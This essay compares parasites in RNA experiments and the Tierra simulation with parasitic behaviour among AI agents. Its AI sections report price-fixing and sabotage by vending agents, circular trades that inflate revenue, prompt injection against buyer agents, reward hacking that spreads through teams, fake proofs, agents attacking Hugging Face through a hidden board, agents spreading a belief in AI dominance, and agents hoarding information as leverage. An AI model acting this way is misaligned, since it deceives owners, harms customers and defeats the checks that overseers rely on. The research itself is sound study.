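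When sellers fix prices, their agreement is what harms customers, so the right comparison is with the same sellers setting their prices independently. The with-and-without test compares them with no seller instead. By that test they are not parasites of their customers, because a customer who buys willingly would usually be worse off without a seller.

TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds. A customer who pays for a faulty product and gets no refund would have been better off without the machine, so the seller is parasitic on that customer, even if most others are satisfied. Futurism reports that Claude also sold snacks to desperate rivals at a large markup, which is hard bargaining, and deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers, which is sabotage.

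Such conduct depends partly on training. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Anthropic attributed the behaviour to training models for business tasks and to resist hostile agents, and that it disappeared when Anthropic omitted this training from Claude Opus 4.8. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. Deceptive bargaining then returned in Claude Fable 5, which planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

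Agents can also collude against the people who judge their results. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet financial targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades, in which goods return to their original seller, to inflate its revenue or income. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part, so the scheme worked only with other partners. These trades take effort but produce no coffee, and an owner who paid a bonus for the inflated figures would be the host.

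### Manipulating an AI buyer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily a business can mislead an agent that shops for someone else. In Microsoft's simulated market, assistant agents buy from restaurants and contractors that have their own agents. The researchers added fake awards, fake reviews or scare stories about competitors to some business descriptions. They also tried prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the buyer's model.

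Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all manipulation. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also fairly resistant, but aggressive prompt injection sometimes worked on it in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the manipulative business. All these models are now more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence of how today's best models would perform.

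Diverting a payment is not always parasitic. In this market, an order that meets all of a customer's needs is worth about twice its average price, and any other order is worth nothing. If a fake award influences a customer to pay $10 for a suitable meal worth $20, the customer still gains $10, and only honest competitors lose. If the restaurant lacks something the customer needs, the customer loses the whole $10, and the restaurant has acted as a parasite. The number of diverted payments alone does not distinguish these outcomes.

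The buyers also had a weakness that businesses could exploit without lying. They chose the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and the third almost never. Replying first usually gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and the smallest advantage was 4.5-fold. Businesses in such a market would gain more by replying faster than by improving their food or lowering their prices, so they could end up in a speed race like the one in share trading.

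## Parasites that use another's means of copying

Some parasites lack the machinery to reproduce, so they multiply by using a host's, as viruses do inside cells. The host loses the time, materials or space that go into the parasite's copies.

### Why copying systems breed parasites

In the thought experiment by Koonin and colleagues, a molecule that has lost the instructions for building a copier still gets copied because it keeps its tag, which is all the copier responds to. In the 1960s, Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues saw viral RNA lose instructions in this way and become shorter in test tubes that already contained the copier.

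A host could protect itself by making its whole sequence the tag, so the copier would reject any molecule missing a piece. Koonin and colleagues argue that such a host would not last. Checking a whole sequence takes more resources than checking a short tag and brings no benefit while there are no parasites. Hosts with shorter tags would outgrow the protected ones, and parasites could then appear again.

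Their equations describe what a parasite does in a well-mixed population, where any molecule can meet any other. Let R be the density of hosts and P the density of parasites. A parasite is q times shorter than a host, so it copies q times as fast and uses 1/q of the material. K is the density of hosts at which the resources run out, so the unused share of resources is

u = 1 − (R + P/q) / K

Both types need to meet a host that acts as the copier, so both growth terms contain R. If hosts have no defences and both types decay at the same rate d, the equations become

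dR/dt = R × R × u − d × R

dP/dt = q × P × R × u − d × P

Per molecule, hosts grow at the rate R × u − d and parasites at q × R × u − d. The ratio of parasites to hosts grows at the difference between these rates:

growth rate of P/R = (q − 1) × R × u

For a given amount of unused resources, the ratio therefore rises in proportion to the density of hosts. Suppose K is 10, d is 1.6 and parasites are half as long as hosts, so q is 2. Without parasites, hosts settle at a density of 8. If their density falls below 2, they die out because they meet too rarely to replace the molecules that decay. The table starts with one parasite for every hundred hosts.

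| Time | Hosts | Parasites | Parasites per host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 12 |

The parasites outgrow the hosts until there are too few hosts to copy either type, and then both disappear. Removing every parasite at time 4 would save the hosts, but by time 5 it would be too late because the host density is already below 2.

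Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues (2018), in *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts*, worked out all the possible outcomes of this model. A parasite whose advantage is too small to overcome the hosts' defences dies out, and one with a larger advantage destroys the hosts and itself, so hosts and parasites never coexist stably. Making the parasite more harmful to its hosts didn't change this. Stable coexistence became possible when the parasite's growth depended only on the number of hosts, not on resources outside them. A small virus that gets everything it needs from its host cell roughly fits this case.

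### How strong the argument is

Eric van Nimwegen, who reviewed the paper by Koonin and colleagues, agreed that parasite-free populations are hard to maintain but did not think the argument was a proof, because nature may have kinds of self-copying systems that nobody has imagined. He also suggested that well-defended hosts might persist alongside poorly defended ones that sustain the parasites. Koonin and colleagues replied that they saw no evidence for such a mixture.

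Their sharpest disagreement was over physics. The paper uses the laws of thermodynamics to derive how much energy it takes to check a sequence. Van Nimwegen considered this irrelevant, since living things use energy whenever they reproduce. He also pointed out that the bacterium *E. coli* makes an error in only about one in a thousand copies of its genome, so accurate copying may not be very demanding. Most of the argument holds despite this objection, because it requires that full protection have some disadvantage, whatever the source, and that deletions happen occasionally.

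Parasites may take longer to establish themselves than the thought experiment implies, since it also assumes that a damaged host makes a good parasite straight away. *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation* (Colizzi and Hogeweg, 2016) cites earlier simulations of folding RNA in which this was only partly true. A few mutations could turn a host into a parasite, but it took several more to make the parasite efficient enough to found a lasting lineage. Hosts also evolved sequences whose close mutants were not strongly parasitic.

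### How compartments and distance protect hosts

In the well-mixed model, every parasite can reach every host, so dividing the population into compartments limits the damage. Suppose parasites land in droplets at random, with an average of 0.5 per droplet. About 61% of droplets then contain no parasites, and the hosts in them can multiply freely. If the average is 5 per droplet, fewer than 1% of droplets contain none. *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules* reaches a similar conclusion for compartments that form and dissolve repeatedly.

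In that paper's model, hosts survived under a wide range of conditions but stayed common only when each compartment started with about one molecule.

Compartments also let selection act on whole groups. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* (Szilágyi, Kovács and colleagues, 2020) simulates primitive cells that each need three genes, A, B and C, to grow. The genes compete for copying inside the cell. None is a pure parasite, since the cell needs all three, but one that multiplies at the others' expense harms the cell, which grows fastest with a balanced set.

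Genes in the simulation could join into chains. A chain of three took three times as long to copy as a single gene, so single genes had the advantage inside a cell, but chains still took over. When cells divided at 21 genes, about 49% of all genes ended up in three-gene chains and 21% in six-gene chains, while only 6% remained single. Most of these chains had equal numbers of A, B and C.

Chains outcompete single genes because a dividing cell splits its genes at random between its daughters. Suppose a cell has four single copies of each of three genes, and each copy is equally likely to go to either daughter. A daughter then lacks at least one of the genes about 18% of the time. A daughter that receives an ABC chain has all three, and no gene in the chain can multiply faster than the others. Longer chains are risky in small cells. If a cell divides when it has 12 genes, arranged in two six-gene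 chains, then half the time one daughter gets neither chain.

Hosts can survive without compartments if molecules move slowly. Colizzi and Hogeweg simulated hosts and parasites on a grid where each molecule interacts only with its neighbours. Hosts spread into empty space, parasites follow and overrun them, and both die out locally, which leaves empty space for other hosts. The population forms travelling waves, with hosts at the front and parasites behind.

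Parasites even made the hosts better copiers. Without parasites, hosts evolved to copy each other as little as they could without dying out, because a molecule cannot be copied while it is copying another. With parasites that attached to copiers at least 1.7 times as readily as hosts did, the hosts evolved to attach to other molecules at the maximum rate the simulation allowed. The parasites kept clearing space, and the hosts that copied each other fastest filled it first. An individual host would still be better off without a parasite beside it, but over many generations the parasites kept the hosts' copying from declining.

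### Parasites in evolving RNA

In *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2020) observed parasites arise among real molecules. Their host was an RNA about 2,040 letters long, with a gene for the main part of an enzyme that copies RNA. They put it in tiny droplets with the bacterial components that build proteins. Every five hours, for 120 rounds, they replaced 80% of the droplets with fresh ones and stirred the mixture so that droplets merged and split.

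The experiment started without parasites, but the researchers detected one within two rounds. It was about 220 letters long and had lost the entire enzyme gene. For about 35 rounds, the numbers of hosts and parasites rose and fell in a fairly regular cycle. The hosts then became more resistant, and two longer parasites appeared after round 90. To test whether hosts and parasites were adapting to each other, the researchers mixed equal amounts of a host and a parasite from different rounds and let them copy for three hours.

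| Host from round | Parasite from round | Growth of the parasite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | About 200-fold |
| 99 | 13 | Almost none |
| 99 | 99 | About 20-fold |
| 115 | 99 | Less than 2-fold |
| 115 | 115 | About 20-fold |

Alongside the first parasite, the original host did not even double, while the host from round 99 multiplied about 700-fold. Each new host blocked the previous parasite, and a new parasite then overcame that host's defences.

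The later parasites were about 1,070 and 510 letters long, although shorter molecules copy faster. Furubayashi and colleagues think the hosts' enzyme had evolved to recognise a stretch inside its own gene, which the first parasite lacked and the later ones partly kept. This is a small step towards the host whose whole sequence is the tag. It forced parasites to carry more of the gene and give up some of their speed advantage, but it didn't keep them out.

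*Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi, 2022) continued the experiment to 240 rounds. Three host lineages and two parasite lineages persisted together. One host's enzyme copied all five types. One parasite depended on that host alone, while the other could use the enzymes of all three hosts. Two further runs, started from droplets saved during the first experiment, also produced several coexisting lineages.

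Mizuuchi and colleagues then took one molecule from each lineage and grew the five together. One host soon disappeared, and the other four types lasted for at least 22 rounds. In simulations, removing any one of those four tended to eliminate at least one of the others. Without the specialist parasite, for instance, its host outcompeted another host, so the second host benefited from the parasite that harmed the first. The researchers confirmed the effect of only one removal in the laboratory, where the specialist parasite died out without its host. When they left out any of the other types, it soon reappeared, through contamination or new mutations.

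A molecule's length doesn't always show whether it is a parasite. In an earlier experiment by the same group, about 60% of the full-length hosts did not make a working enzyme, so they too depended on enzymes from other molecules.

### Parasites in Tierra

In 1991, the ecologist Thomas Ray described similar events among computer programs. His system, Tierra, was a simulated computer whose memory held many short programs, each with its own simulated processor. Ray started it with a single program of 80 instructions. The program found the patterns that marked its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved that much memory, and called a routine that copied it there. Tierra flipped bits at random, and when the memory filled up, it deleted mainly the oldest programs and those that made errors.

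A program could write only to its own memory and the block it had reserved, but it could read and run code anywhere. It found its copying routine by searching nearby memory for a particular pattern. In one mutant, a flipped bit changed the pattern at the start of that routine into the pattern that marked the end of a program. The mutant therefore measured its own length as 45 instructions and copied only those.

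Because of the mutation, its offspring had no copying routine, but as in the thought experiment, they kept what they needed to use one. When one of them searched for the routine, it found a neighbour's and ran it. A 45-instruction program could not reproduce on its own, but it multiplied quickly among full-length programs because it had little more than half as much to copy.

Each of these parasites used its own processor to run its host's code, so it did not slow the host's own copying. The parasites harmed hosts only by competing with them for memory. RNA parasites do more direct damage, because an enzyme cannot copy a host while it is copying a parasite.

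Ray then saw 79-instruction hosts that the first parasites could not exploit, followed by 51-instruction parasites that could exploit them. Another type, the hyper-parasite, could reproduce by itself but also exploited parasites. When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite's code replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. The parasites died out as a result.

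With the parasites gone, the remaining programs were closely related, and some evolved to depend on each other. These "social" programs of 61 instructions could reproduce only in groups, because each used its neighbours' code for part of the process. Cheaters of 27 instructions then occupied the space between them and captured processors passing from one program to the next.

Ray didn't program any of these strategies, but his design made them easier to evolve. Programs could run each other's code, and a search for a missing routine continued into neighbouring memory. If programs had been able to run only their own code, the 45-instruction mutant could not have reproduced.

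### A shortcut that spreads among AI agents

Language-model agents in a team do not usually copy themselves, but they read each other's work, so a way of working can spread from one to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies this spread for reward hacking, which means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. Its 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played.

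Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could fail the test or report that it was faulty, while a cheating agent typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, which usually showed whether each had been accepted.

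The figures below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. They come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| An empty team record and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
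| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The contrast between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. Those agents worked in live teams, and a problem that encourages cheating raises both the chance that the record contains a cheat and the chance that the next agent cheats. Vaid avoided this confound in other experiments by planting the records. With no cheat in the record, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 44% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 17% and GPT-4.1 9%. With one accepted cheat in it, Luna's rate was 96%, Terra's 58% and GPT-4.1's 86%.

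Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't show that Anthropic's models are immune in general, since Vaid tested only one of them. According to Vaid, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

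A cheat in the record probably influenced agents in two ways, by suggesting that cheating is allowed and by showing them how to do it. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation. So does the finding that 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when told that code passing the tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record and were not told this. But most agents also copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected, which suggests that they learned the method from it.

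### Networks and warnings

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

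These results come from one programming problem. In the networks that worked on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. So a cheat doesn't spread through every network that contains one, and two problems are too few to show how often one does.

Honest agents could slow the spread by warning the others. In the networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. In a smaller experiment with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. Warnings worked better before the record showed the cheat as accepted. Once it did, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

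Cheats have also spread in groups where nobody deliberately introduced one. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove and automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found a flaw in the proof checker, and tbreak reports that fake proofs covered all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents examined the fakes and filed complaints.

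Anderson describes a more serious case, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test and shared methods on a hidden message board. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced each other. Vaid's planted records avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

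### A parasite or a bad habit?

A copied shortcut resembles the shortened molecule in the thought experiment. Passing the tests is supposed to show that code works, just as the tag normally belongs to a molecule with working instructions, but the shortcut passes the tests without working code.

The shortcut can also pass the with-and-without test if we treat it as the agent, as with a chain letter. It "gains" because more programs contain it, and the host is the person who wanted working software. The AI agents that use the shortcut are not clearly harmed, since their work gets accepted.

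Still, "bad habit" describes most of Vaid's results better than "parasite" does. A third of team agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy, which means many agents came up with their cheats independently. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A parasite has to spread between hosts, and this shortcut mostly failed to spread without a shared record that showed it to new agents.

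The comparison with parasites fits better when the system itself makes the copies. DeepMind's shared library distributed every accepted proof, fake or genuine. Hu and colleagues found that reward hacking can also lead a system to send more tasks to the agents that cheat, which gives them more chances to pass the hack on. If a developer then trained new models on accepted work, the hack could outlast the agents that invented it. Vaid considers it an open question whether this would produce lasting misbehaviour.

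### Messages that ask for their own copying

Some messages spread because they persuade the reader to pass them on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether such messages can spread among language-model agents. They gave one member of a six-agent coding team a belief and a drive to share it, then checked the other agents' notes for signs that they had adopted it. The beliefs included harmless ones, such as a deep love of whales, and harmful ones, such as the idea that AI should dominate people.

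The harmless beliefs generally spread more easily. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model adopted the belief in AI dominance, while GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. Teams that adopted a belief could get distracted from their work. One group of Claude Haiku agents started designing software to translate whale sounds instead of finishing its coding task. The host here is whoever assigned the task and is paying for the agents' time.

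In a second experiment, agents met in pairs, and each kept only its files between meetings. If a carrier converts a new agent with probability p, the message can keep spreading only if each carrier meets more than 1/p agents. If p is 20%, for example, each carrier would have to meet more than five.

The messages often changed as they passed from agent to agent. One began as a call for AI rights, but after several meetings all that remained was a commitment to treat the next agent as a real mind and to ask it to do the same. In some chains, the message kept spreading just as well after its original belief had faded. This is similar to an RNA parasite that loses its genes but keeps its tag, although the cause is different. The agents reworded the message and tended to make it more acceptable to themselves, whereas the RNA lost genes because shorter molecules copy faster.

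A brief warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. Anderson suggests that this finding may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the kinds of ideas that would arise and spread in real groups of agents.

### Chatbot personas

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez argued that some chatbot personas were spreading through their users, sometimes at the users' expense. Lopez collected public posts, many of them on Reddit, by users who believed their chatbot had awakened as a lasting personality. Most cases involved ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The personas expressed similar themes, such as spirals, consciousness and their own survival. Some users posted manifestos for them or prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other chatbots.

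The posts show that people shared such prompts, but not that sharing them made the personas common. Many people were using the same model, so similar conversations could have produced similar personas without any copying. The experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues make this explanation more plausible. Language about consciousness, persistence and resonance kept appearing in the messages in these experiments, largely regardless of which belief a message was meant to spread. Models may associate these themes with ideas that spread.

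Public posts are also poor evidence of harm. They leave out people who tried such a prompt and lost interest, and they cannot show how users would have fared without the persona. Some users may have been lonely or unwell beforehand, and some said the relationship helped them. To show that a persona is a parasite, researchers would need evidence that seeing a shared prompt makes people more likely to pass it on, and that those people end up worse off than similar users who never saw it.

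## AI agents that leave the work to their teammates

An agent on a team can share in the result while doing almost none of the work. Its inactivity looks much the same from outside, whatever the cause. The agent may have learned that its partner earns the reward anyway, or it may be withholding help for its own advantage. It may also be following its instructions exactly, or not know what its teammates need. These causes need different remedies, and most of them do not make the agent a parasite.

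### How a shared reward produces a lazy agent

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and repeats those that earn more reward. When several agents learn as a team, designers often give them all the same reward for the team's result. The shared reward matches the designer's goal, but each agent can learn very little from it about the effect of its own actions.

Suppose two agents learn to play football, and both receive one point whenever their team scores. The team gets one shot per attack. Agent A already scores with 50% of its shots, while agent B scores with 10%. B therefore receives an average of 0.5 points per attack when it stands still and lets A shoot, but only 0.1 when it takes the shot. The learning algorithm reinforces standing still, so B learns to leave the shooting to A. With practice, B might have reached 60%, but it stops trying long before that.

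Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, named this the "lazy agent" problem and illustrated it with a similar football example from an earlier thesis. In their simple two-player maze games, a central program controlling both players often settled on a routine in which one worked and the other did nothing. When the players learned separately, each could see only a few squares around itself, so it often received rewards for things its partner had done out of sight.

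One remedy was to have a network estimate a separate value for each of two players' actions, based on what that player could see. The network added the two values and learned to make the sum predict the team's reward. Each player then chose the action with the highest estimated value for that player. In one game, the team earned 3 points when a player picked up an object and 5 when the player delivered it. The network learned to credit most of these points to the right player, although it received only the team's total. An older method, difference rewards, rewards each agent according to how much its action changed the team's result.

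Splitting the value this way clearly worked better than central control or separate learning. But when the players had to pass through a single narrow corridor, one could still become lazy. Sunehag and colleagues solved this by giving both players the same network weights, so that anything one learned was available to the other.

### A language-model agent that handed in blanks

Lazy agents also appear in teams of language models. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, in which two agents take turns to solve a mathematics problem. A planning agent breaks the problem into steps and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. Training rewards both agents only for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often gave a blank response or repeated what the planning agent had written, which left the planning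 agent to solve the problem.

This was surprising because the agents take turns, so a blank reply gives the planner nothing to build on and ought to lower the reward for both. The two agents also share weights, which had prevented laziness in the maze game. However, each has its own instructions, so the model can learn to work in one role and do nothing in the other.

Zhang and colleagues measured each turn's influence by blocking the model's attention to that turn's text and seeing how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Both agents had considerable influence before training, but the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero as training went on. An instruction to avoid trivial replies restored only part of it. This measure can reveal an idle agent, but a high score does not prove that an agent is useful, because a mistake can influence the next turn as much as a good idea.

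Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training formula, which divides the learning signal from each conversation by its number of turns to keep long conversations from dominating. If one conversation reaches the right answer in two turns and another in six, each turn in the short one keeps half of its signal, while each turn in the long one keeps a sixth. Training reinforces the short conversation more strongly unless the turns in the long one start with at least three times the signal. Early in training, conversations with blank or copied replies were shorter than others, so the formula favoured them.

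The paper also argues that when both answers are wrong, short conversations have an advantage because they receive a smaller penalty. But its formula implies the opposite, since a penalty divided by two is larger than the same penalty divided by six. The division should therefore encourage laziness only in conversations that end with the right answer.

The proposed fix, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and rewards turns that influence the next one. To make the influence scores more reliable, it averages them over similar turns in other conversations, an idea borrowed from the Shapley value. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart, and rewards this if discarding that work makes the model more confident in a right answer or less confident in a wrong one.

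| Setup | Average score, 7-billion-parameter model | Average score, 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, no training | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| One agent, trained | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents, trained with Dr. MAMR | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, two agents scored lower than one with ReMA and higher than one with Dr. MAMR. With the larger model, the gain over a single agent came from five of the seven benchmarks. One of those five has only 30 problems, so its rise from 17% to 27% is three more correct answers.

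Correcting the formula was not enough on its own, because the division was probably only part of the cause. Agents could still be lazy when the reward ignored who did the work. On a set of olympiad problems, the smaller model scored 52.3% with all three changes, 47.9% when Zhang and colleagues put the division back, and 45.3% when they instead removed the reward for influence.

### Unwilling to help or unable to

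Agents can also fail their teammates without any training that favours idleness. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents would help each other when they lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model, holding 100 pieces of information between them, played 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four specific pieces. A public directory showed who held what. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked, and a sender kept its own copy.

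Every agent had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue, but its payoff depended only on the tasks it completed itself. Sending a piece to another agent helped the group but did not change the sender's payoff. A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking for what it needed, sending what others requested and submitting each task as soon as it was finished.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. In one version, the system made all the requests, so a poor result suggested that agents were not answering them. In another, the system answered every request, so a poor result meant that agents were failing to ask for the right pieces or to submit their tasks. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the 204 that the simple program completed.

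| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the tasks but often did not help others with theirs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash helped readily but was bad at getting what it needed. About 39% of o3's private notes contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, and one described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. Bargaining made little sense in this game, because agents could share everything with each other at no loss to themselves.

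The result for o3-mini is harder to explain. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, which an unwilling agent would not have done, yet it completed far fewer tasks when the requests were automatic. The automatic system asked the listed holders for every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have handled so many requests poorly. If so, this version of the game measures an agent's ability to handle many requests as well as its willingness to help.

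A model's general ability did not predict its performance, though eight models are too few to rule out a connection. All eight date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of how today's best models behave.

Yadav and colleagues then tested some remedies. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the maximum. A short list of rules telling agents to ask, send and submit raised o3's output by 83%. The same rules doubled GPT-5 Mini's output, while the bonus raised it by 75%. GPT-5 Mini had appeared to withhold help, but its low output apparently also came from a lack of instructions on how to cooperate. When agents could not see teammates' earnings, public messages or their own earlier notes, most models did better, but Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%.

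### Thirty agents and fewer than two independent answers

An agent can do a lot of work and still add almost nothing if its teammates give the same answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured this redundancy in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The effect is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, who published measurements in 1913 showing that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard, on average, as the group grows. Psychologists attribute such losses partly to poor coordination and partly to reduced effort, which they call social loafing.

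The law for language models starts from a standard result in statistics. Suppose N agents answer a question, the answers each have variance s², and any two answers have correlation ρ. The average of the answers then has variance

s² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The average of n independent answers would have variance s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent answers that would be worth as much as the N correlated ones:

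N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Bertalanič and Fortuna assume that the correlation changes with team size according to ρ = cN^(−β), where c and β are numbers they fit to the data. Dividing by N then gives their law:

N_eff / N = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

If β is 0, N_eff cannot exceed 1/c, however many agents join. If β is between 0 and 1, N_eff keeps growing, but each new agent adds less. N_eff grows in proportion to the team's size only if β is at least 1.

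When copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, debated difficult arithmetic problems, c was 0.57 and β was 0.014. For 30 agents, N_eff is therefore 30 / (1 + 0.57 × 29 × 30^(−0.014)), or about 1.8. When each agent reviewed its own answer instead of reading the others', c was 0.34 and β was 0.252, which gives an N_eff of about 5.8 for 30 agents.

However, the teams whose agents reviewed their own work were not clearly more accurate. Accuracy rose from about 10% for a single attempt to 26–28% under both methods. N_eff measures how varied the answers are, and on these problems much of the variety came from different wrong answers. When all agents give the same correct answer, N_eff is 1. Five copies of a stronger model that was right 87% of the time on its own had an N_eff of 1.02.

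The law measures redundant evidence. It does not show that any agent withheld effort, because every agent reads the question and writes a full answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe the comparison with human groups as only an analogy. The agents can substitute for each other, and mixing three families of models reduced this redundancy, raising the limit on N_eff for the arithmetic problems from about 1.8 to 2.9.

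Adding teammates can also bring little benefit when one agent already does well alone. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, and found that a single agent's performance best predicted whether a team would help. Once that performance passed a certain level, extra agents were unlikely to improve the result. This rule correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of test cases on two software benchmarks.

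### When nobody is responsible for the whole

A team can also fail when every member does its own job but nobody takes responsibility for the overall result. Psychologists studying emergencies found that people are less likely to step in when others are present, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in teams of nine agents. A manager divided a programming project into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. The coders could not message each other, but all nine agents ran on the same model and worked on shared files.

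One project was a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents could not meet both goals because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest needed to reach 95%, and discharging everyone else would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The other project was a news recommender that had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation, and the agents could not meet both of those goals either.

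The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases caught, or the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many points lower the teams scored than a single agent running on the same model.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
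| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so neither a model's ability nor its result on one task shows how well it will work in a team. The scores also do not measure effort, because a program could catch every case of sepsis just by treating every patient. A team with a low safety score may have put more work into meeting the budget.

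Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished sepsis program on real data, so the teams often failed to notice how many cases it missed. When an agent on a team did notice, it was less likely than a single agent to fix the problem. Some agents ignored it, explained it away or left it to a teammate. A coder that stays within its assigned part is following instructions, though, and one that rewrote its teammates' code whenever it saw fit could also do damage.

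Across all five models, the average gap on the sepsis task was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10, so something else must explain most of that gap.

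The most reliable remedy on both tasks was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams running on every model back to at least the level of a single agent. Naming a safety lead without the document also helped, but less consistently. The document did not make agents test more, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious.

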